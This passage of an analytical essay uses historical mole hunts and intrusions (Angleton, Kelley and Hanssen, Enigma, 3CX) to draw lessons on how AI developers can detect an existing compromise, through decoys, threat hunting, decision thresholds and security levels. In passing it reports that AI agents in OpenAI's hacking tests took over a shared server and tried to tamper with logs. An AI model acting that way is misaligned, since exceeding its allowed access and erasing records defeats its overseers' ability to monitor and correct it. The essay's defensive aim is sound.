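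Tennent Bagley, a retired CIA officer and friend of Angleton's, defended him at a 2012 conference whose proceedings appear in Hoffman and Ostermann (2014), *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*. Bagley argued that critics had invented a caricature of Angleton as paranoid, and that historians still knew too little about Soviet deceptions to judge him. The second point is fair, since many files remain secret, but it does not justify the treatment of Karlow or Bennett, because Angleton needed to establish their guilt at the time.

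After the CIA dismissed Angleton in 1974, hostility to him became the accepted view within the agency. That hostility may help explain why the Soviet division was so reluctant to suspect its own officers in 1986, although Ames's colleagues had other reasons to trust one another.

### Brian Kelley and Robert Hanssen

The FBI made both errors at once. After Ames's arrest in 1994, it looked for another traitor who had betrayed American operations. Someone had warned the Russians about one of them, the investigation of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. Brian Kelley, the CIA officer who had uncovered the Bloch case, told CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA had known of it. Investigators eliminated all of them except Kelley.

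Eliminating suspects from a list can identify the culprit only if the culprit is on it. FBI staff had also known about the Bloch case, and one of them, Robert Hanssen, had disclosed it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General calls the initial choice of Kelley understandable but finds that the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during this search. The joint FBI and CIA report of 1993 had listed 40 CIA employees with access to the lost cases but included no comparable list for the FBI.

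The FBI then tested Kelley, who passed a polygraph. An FBI agent posing as a Russian came to his door and offered to help him escape, and Kelley reported the visit the next morning. His lawyer, John Moustakas, says that the investigators took each result as proof of how skilled a spy he was. Kelley (2008) says in *The Movie Breach* that they nicknamed him the "Evil Genius".

Passing a polygraph can be evidence of guilt only if failing it would have been evidence of innocence, which nobody believed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the investigators were 80% sure of Kelley's guilt. If nine in ten innocent people would pass the polygraph and half of spies would, the odds of guilt fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. If nine in ten innocent people would report the visitor and only three in ten spies would, the odds fall further, to about 0.74 to 1. Together, the two results should have reduced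 the investigators' confidence from 80% to about 43%.

About eight of the 25 investigators believed Kelley. Senior FBI managers also had doubts, but they did not mention them in the 70-page report they sent to the Justice Department. Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent, suggested early in 1999 that the mole might be in the FBI. He says he was told that the official responsible was 99.9% sure there was no such spy. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent already convicted of spying, had mentioned Hanssen as someone to look at.

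David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads kept pointing to the CIA and that the FBI could not examine every employee's finances just because there might be a mole. That would have been a large undertaking, but the FBI could have checked who was searching its case files. Hanssen had searched them many times for his own name and address, which an innocent employee would find hard to explain.

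The CIA suspended Kelley on full pay for a year and a half from August 1999. Investigators told his relatives and friends that he was a Russian agent. Suspecting the wrong man also harmed national security. In the spring of 1999 Hanssen, who had stopped spying in 1991, came across the Kelley investigation in the FBI's computer system. The Inspector General cites this discovery and Hanssen's debts as reasons he went back to the Russians. He then told them about two FBI sources in their intelligence services and several people under investigation. His earlier betrayals had contributed to at least three executions, but those happened before the FBI suspected Kelley.

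The hunters eventually bought a Russian file on the mole, expecting it to convict Kelley. It cost $7 million, according to a book by Wise that Kelley cites. The file contained a tape of the spy talking to a Soviet contact. The voice was not Kelley's, and some investigators suggested he had used an intermediary. Then somebody recognized the voice as Hanssen's. Szady is right that continuing the search led to the spy, but the search succeeded because the FBI obtained evidence that could contradict its theory.

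### Do organizations prefer to blame traitors?

An insider caused the damage in three of the 13 cases in the table (Ames, Hanssen and Ding). Ames also contributed to the FBI's losses. In eight cases, an adversary defeated a cipher, network or other system, though this is only probable for the CIA's websites. SOE's trouble came from captured agents and their radios, and OpenAI's came from its own AI agents.

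The claim that organizations prefer to blame traitors describes Enigma reasonably well but fails as a general rule. In the ten cases without a traitor, the German navy blamed one, along with radar and captured keys, and so did some CIA investigators after 2010. The other eight organizations mostly blamed something else. 3CX hardly considered what to blame, because it thought there was nothing wrong with its software. When there was a traitor, the CIA spent years on other theories, and the FBI accepted that there was one, but only at another agency.

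A narrower claim is that organizations prefer the explanation that lets their work continue. This fits the navy's suspicion of traitors, the CIA's reluctance to suspect one, SOE's continued parachute drops, Nortel's new passwords and OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests. Angleton is the clearest exception, because his theory disrupted the CIA's operations against the Soviet Union. Extending the claim to include him, on the grounds that his theory kept his own staff busy, would make it fit almost any outcome, since someone usually benefits.

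False positives and careless operators are often the most common causes of warning signs, so an organization can blame them without preferring explanations that let work continue. OpenAI's decision of July 2026 is better evidence of such a preference than 3CX's first reaction, because OpenAI already knew that something had taken over its server when it restarted the tests.

If the claim is right, organizations should also accept bad news sooner when they can easily replace the compromised system. The Allies were preparing Naval Cipher No. 5 before they proved that No. 3 was broken, and Microsoft could disable a stolen key without shutting down its email service. 3CX is evidence against this prediction, although its delay lasted only about a week, while the German navy's lasted until the surrender.

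## How an AI developer can test whether it has been compromised

An AI developer can have its secrets stolen without noticing, because a thief copies files and leaves the originals in place. To test whether this has happened, the developer has to know what it is protecting and what a theft would look like from inside the company.

Model weights are the most obvious target. They are large files that ought to sit on a few guarded servers, but RAND, a research organization, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that backups, researchers' local copies and files left over from training may be less secure, and that the security team may not know they exist. Training methods are harder to guard. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that these methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories,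 so a thief may need only a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hackers working with permission tried to capture sensitive information just by looking around, and succeeded in 91% of attempts. A developer also has business plans, data centre designs and unreleased models to protect.

A theft might produce anomalies like these, each of which could also have an innocent cause:

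| Anomaly | What a thief might have done | Innocent explanation | What would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large transfer from a server that holds weights | Copied the weights | A backup, or a move to another data centre | A matching job that somebody had scheduled |
| An unexpected copy of the weights | Left it there to collect later | A file left over from training | Records of who made it and who has read it |
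| An engineer's account in use at 3 a.m. | Stolen the password | Travel or a deadline | A telephone call to the engineer |
| A gap in the logs | Deleted the entries | A full disk | A second copy of the logs, stored elsewhere |
| A rival's unexpectedly similar result | Stolen the training method | Independent discovery or a published paper | Matching details that serve no technical purpose |

The rival's result is the hardest to interpret. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that matches last year's result with a third of the computing power may therefore only be keeping up with the field. If a thief had a 60% chance of matching a particular advance within six months, and an honest rival had a 30% chance (both figures are invented),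 a match would raise a 5% suspicion of theft to less than 10%.

### One record of unexplained anomalies

The German naval staff, SOE and the CIA all explained away clues one at a time. A developer can avoid this by keeping a single record of every anomaly that nobody has fully explained and reviewing all of it each month. The record should include the reviewers' latest estimate of the probability of a compromise, so that the next review starts from that estimate instead of the original 5%. The reviewers can then compare how many entries a single intruder would explain with how many separate accidents it would take to explain the same entries without one.

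The best evidence for keeping a record of doubtful cases is a single success, that of the American section that kept its doubtful convoy cases together until HX 237 settled the matter. Keeping the record would take only a few people's time. But an intruder who read it would learn exactly what the company had noticed, so the company should keep it off the network under suspicion.

A shared record conflicts with compartmentalization, the central principle of the 2026 RAND report. Compartmentalization gives each team only the secrets it needs, so that one stolen account exposes only some of them. But it also splits up the evidence of a compromise, as it did among Germany's six cryptologic organizations. The report partly addresses this by having the company collect records of movements between compartments in one place and look for unusual patterns. A few investigators would still need to see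 the anomalies from every compartment, which would make them valuable targets.

### Trials of a technique for comparing explanations

Intelligence agencies teach the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), a technique for comparing rival explanations. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. The analyst scores each hypothesis on its negative ratings alone and chooses the one with the least evidence against it.

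This scoring can give strange results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example. Of five pieces of evidence, four strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it. For hypothesis B, one piece is weakly in favour, one is weakly against and three are neutral. The scoring favours B, although almost nothing supports it. A German officer who used ACH after Tarafal Bay could have rejected the hypothesis that the cipher was broken solely because the British had sent only one submarine.

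Mandel and colleagues also tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, learned and used the technique, while the others worked however they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that a detained man came from each of four invented tribes, given the tribes' relative sizes and how common 12 characteristics were in each. The analysts who used ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate.

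Earlier evidence for ACH was thin. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among non-analysts but had no effect on analysts. In a 2014 study that had not been peer-reviewed, the people who did not use ACH were the most accurate. A 2017 review nevertheless called the evidence for ACH highly credible, a conclusion that Mandel and colleagues reject.

ACH may suit security investigations particularly badly. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) note in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that it departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are initially much more likely than others. This is normal for security alerts, most of which are harmless.

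In the 2018 trial, the researchers used simple arithmetic to cut the average error by 61%. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly, then averaged the answers of several analysts.

The trial was artificial because the analysts worked alone with exact figures and a complete list of hypotheses. Investigators of a real intrusion have no such figures or list, so writing down every explanation they can think of may still help them, if only by making it harder to leave out an unwelcome one. A developer could keep ACH's table, drop its scoring, and ask several investigators to write down their own probabilities before comparing them. If the FBI had averaged its investigators' private estimates of Brian Kelley's guilt, its managers would have found it harder to leave the doubts out of their report.

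### Investigators who do not run the system

Someone who does not run the suspect system has less to lose by condemning it than Maertens did, but the cases give only mixed support for having such a person judge it.

Outside investigators need time to learn how a system works, and using them means more people know the company's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve independent assessments of every compartment for the fourth of their five security levels. Those assessors examine whether somebody could get past the barriers, but they could also look for signs of an earlier breach.

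Even independent investigators can have too narrow a brief, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. A developer should let outside investigators examine earlier alerts and question the staff who explained them.

### Deciding in advance when to act

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after it found that something had taken over a shared server. A rule written beforehand could have kept the tests paused until someone identified the cause.

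Replacing a credential or rebuilding a system is worthwhile when:

*probability of a compromise × harm that replacement would prevent > cost of replacement*

The threshold is therefore different for each action, as these invented figures show:

| Action | Cost | Harm it would prevent | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an administrator's credentials | $10,000 | $5 million | 0.2% |
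| Rebuild a shared server | $200,000 | $10 million | 2% |
| Rebuild a whole training cluster | $30 million | $100 million | 30% |

At a suspicion of 5%, the developer would change the credentials and rebuild the server without waiting for proof of a compromise, but would leave the cluster alone. People who dislike the result may argue the estimate down to 1.9%, so some rules should depend on an event instead. For example, if anyone gains unauthorized control of a server, it stays off until investigators know who did it.

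None of the cases tests such rules, and replacement also has risks. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys after the process contributed to an outage.

A developer can lower the thresholds by making its systems cheaper to replace, or by preparing the replacement early, as the Allies did with Naval Cipher No. 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving administrators special access only for a short, fixed period. At their fourth level, they also recommend replacing hardware in critical environments at short intervals and making important software reproducible, so that different people can independently build identical files from the source code. At 3CX, comparing the company's files with independently built ones might have exposed the malware that intruders added on its build servers.

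Routine replacement also means that no committee has to decide whether the evidence of a compromise is strong enough to act on. If a developer rebuilds its servers every three months, an intruder may lose access even if nobody suspected him. Rebuilding requires spare hardware and staff time, and it interrupts work. The intruder can return if the rebuild preserves his software or leaves his way in open. Replacement also cannot recover what he has already taken, so while a new cipher protects future messages, a stolen copy of a model still works after the servers are rebuilt.

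### Decoys and marked documents

A decoy is a planted file, credential or message that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. It should raise far fewer false positives than an ordinary security product because there are few innocent reasons to touch it. The stolen key that Microsoft disabled became a decoy by accident, since nobody had a legitimate reason to use it after that.

Suppose that a developer puts the chance of a compromise at 5% and plants a folder that appears to contain an unreleased model. Over the next month, an intruder would open the folder 30% of the time, and staff would open it by accident 0.1% of the time. Among 100,000 developers in this position, the results would on average be:

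| | Somebody opens the decoy | Nobody opens it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Not compromised | 95 | 94,905 | 95,000 |

If somebody opens the decoy, the probability of a compromise is 1,500 in 1,595, or about 94%. If nobody does, it is 3,500 in 98,405, or about 3.6%. An opened decoy multiplies the odds of a compromise by 300, but a month in which nobody opens it multiplies them by only about 0.7. A quiet month is therefore weak evidence that the developer has not been compromised, and it does not justify closing the inquiry.

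Adding decoys helps less than one might expect, because some intruders may never touch one. If each of ten decoys had an independent 30% chance of catching any intruder, and none of them did, the probability of an intrusion would fall from 5% to 0.15%. But if half of all intruders know which files they want and never touch a decoy, while the other half touch each decoy 60% of the time, the average is still 30% and ten untouched decoys lower the probability only to about 2.6%. Nearly all the intruders the decoys miss would be those who know which files they want, and they may well do the most harm.

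Decoys take little effort to set up, but they work only if staff and automatic programs leave them alone. If a backup program or a curious employee opened the decoy folder 5% of the time, finding it opened would raise the probability of a compromise to only 24%. The historical evidence that such tests work is encouraging but slight. The CIA's tests of its communications in 1985 correctly found no tap, and Leo Marks's tests of SOE's agents correctly pointed to German control, if his account is accurate.

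Marked documents could help a developer explain a leak or a rival's similar result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest putting a different marker in each user's or team's copy of important data. They also suggest planting slightly altered versions of training recipes and watching for them outside the company. Suppose a recipe contains ten settings, each with two values that work equally well. There are 1,024 combinations, so a rival working independently would match all ten by chance about one time in 1,000. A full match would therefore be stronger evidence of copying than similar performance alone.

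A rival usually keeps its recipe secret, so the developer may never see a match. A thief who compares two copies may notice the differences. Even a clear match shows only whose copy leaked, because someone may have stolen that person's password. Altered recipes could also mislead the developer's own researchers if the changes affected results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their recommendations on expert judgment and published literature, and report no trials of these two measures.

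### Searching on the assumption that an intruder is present

The DNC's IT director kept looking for the intruders in firewall logs that probably could not have revealed them. A better method is *threat hunting*, in which security specialists assume an intruder is already inside, then ask where they would be and what traces they would leave there.

Hunters should examine test machines, old backups and the company's own code, as well as the servers that hold the weights. The 2024 RAND report describes how hackers who attacked the Sands Hotel first broke into a poorly protected test server, where they found a senior engineer's credentials. It also cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, contained an unprotected password, key or other secret.

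Developers can also look for things that their own records don't account for. Microsoft discovered the forged tokens because its identity system had never issued them. A developer could compare every copy of its model weights with a list of the copies it meant to make.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend periodic inspections of sensitive devices, which may include taking them apart to look for hidden hardware. They would also require people in powerful jobs to take holidays and rotate their duties, because a replacement may notice misuse. They recommend keeping security logs in storage that nobody can overwrite, which would have been useful at OpenAI, whose agents tried to tamper with logs.

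A separate team can measure how often the hunters detect an intrusion by planting harmless traces for them to find. If the hunters find 14 out of 20, they miss about 30%, so a search that finds nothing would lower a 5% estimated chance of compromise to about 1.6%. The true miss rate, and therefore the remaining chance of compromise, is probably higher, since a real intruder may hide better than a colleague who wants to set a fair test.

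Threat hunting takes skilled people away from other work, and even good hunters may not recognize a foreign government's methods. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the US National Security Agency offer AI developers and their data centres voluntary help with detecting and analysing threats. The agency may recognize servers or software that attackers used in earlier operations, but the developer would have to decide how much of its network to show a government.

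### Warnings from outsiders and staff

Outsiders are often the first to notice a breach, but the FBI's first warning to the DNC went to the help desk, and 3CX told its customers to take their alerts to the antivirus company. At little cost, a developer can publish a phone number that reaches its security staff at any hour. The staff should call back on a number they found independently to confirm who is calling, then tell a named executive through a channel that the suspected intruder cannot read.

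Confirming the caller's identity does not show that the warning is right. Staff should ask for times, addresses and account names, and offer their own in return. OpenAI and Hugging Face established what had happened in July 2026 by comparing their records.

Employees such as Shields and Aschenbrenner also need a safe way to give warnings. The 2026 RAND report places protected reporting of security concerns at the second of its five levels, among the measures it considers basic. A developer could also promise to answer each concern in writing by a fixed date and to let the employee appeal to a board member.

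People who gave warnings in these cases sometimes suffered for it, but the cases don't show how many more warnings an organization would get by protecting them. Protection will encourage some mistaken reports. The developer can limit the harm to innocent colleagues by asking employees to describe what they saw, not whom they suspect.

### Security levels and legal duties

RAND's 2024 report identified 38 ways an attacker could steal a developer's model weights and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. The talk *Security* explains that the first level protects against amateurs, the third against criminal groups or insiders, and the fifth against a state that has made the developer a priority target.

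Others have since built on these levels. The 2026 report adds five matching levels for training methods and lists 44 ways to steal those methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which over 50 participants are developing a standard for the fifth level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

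The levels mainly describe how hard it is to get in. A developer that reaches a higher level this year may still have an intruder who got in last year. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts leading developers at roughly the third level, which would not stop a state. If that is right, a developer whose work interests foreign governments should perhaps start by assuming a more than 5% chance that it has been compromised.

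The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has four layers of oversight but does not require a search for an existing compromise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the layers: the company monitors its models, including for unintended hacking; an internal team checks the controls; an outside auditor assesses them; and a board committee oversees the work. The auditor must assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

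Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a testing method, so an auditor could choose to look for intruders as part of that assessment. But the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes one of its terms as "police yourselves".

A passage of the EU's code of practice quoted by METR (2025) commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework that must go beyond best practice. A regulator could argue that this includes regular searches for intruders, but the commitment does not mention them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to report certain serious incidents, but neither duty requires a search. METR's framework document, which quotes the code, sets out how a developer decides whether to develop, release or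 use a model. That decision depends on the model's risks and the safeguards against them, not on whether somebody has already stolen the model.

Requiring companies to report incidents does little to stop them from explaining away evidence, because a company that has blamed an anomaly on a harmless fault believes it has nothing to report. A regulator could instead require developers to search for signs of compromise at fixed intervals and tell an auditor how many of the traces planted as a test the searchers found.

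### Cost, trust and endless suspicion

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical training recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. Suppose a developer has a recipe worth $300 million, the chance of a compromise is 5%, and a search has a 25% chance of stopping the intruder from taking it. The search is then worth about $3.75 million, enough to pay a small team for several months. The same calculation may rule out the most expensive measures, such as housing staff beside the laboratory, which their report lists at its fifth level.

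Staff may resent decoys and searches, particularly if they think the company is trying to trap them. In the mole hunts that harmed Karlow and Kelley, investigators focused on each man before they had good evidence against him. A developer can search its systems first, apply the same checks to executives as to other staff, and investigate a person only when evidence points to them. It can also tell staff that decoys exist without saying where they are.

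Some of RAND's stronger measures are harder to reconcile with trusting employees. At the fourth security level, the developer would combine records of employees' movements, travel and communications, and require some employees to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. This might catch a traitor, but employees who feel watched may stop reporting their own mistakes.

No search can reduce the probability of a compromise to zero, so investigators can stop when the probability falls below the threshold for the next action. The empty search in the earlier example left a probability of about 1.6%, which justifies changing credentials but not rebuilding the shared server. If the chance of a new intrusion is 1% each month (another invented figure), the probability will pass 5% again in the fourth month, so the developer could schedule its next search for then. Investigators should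 also write down before each search which results would lower their suspicion, so that they do not repeat Angleton's mistake.
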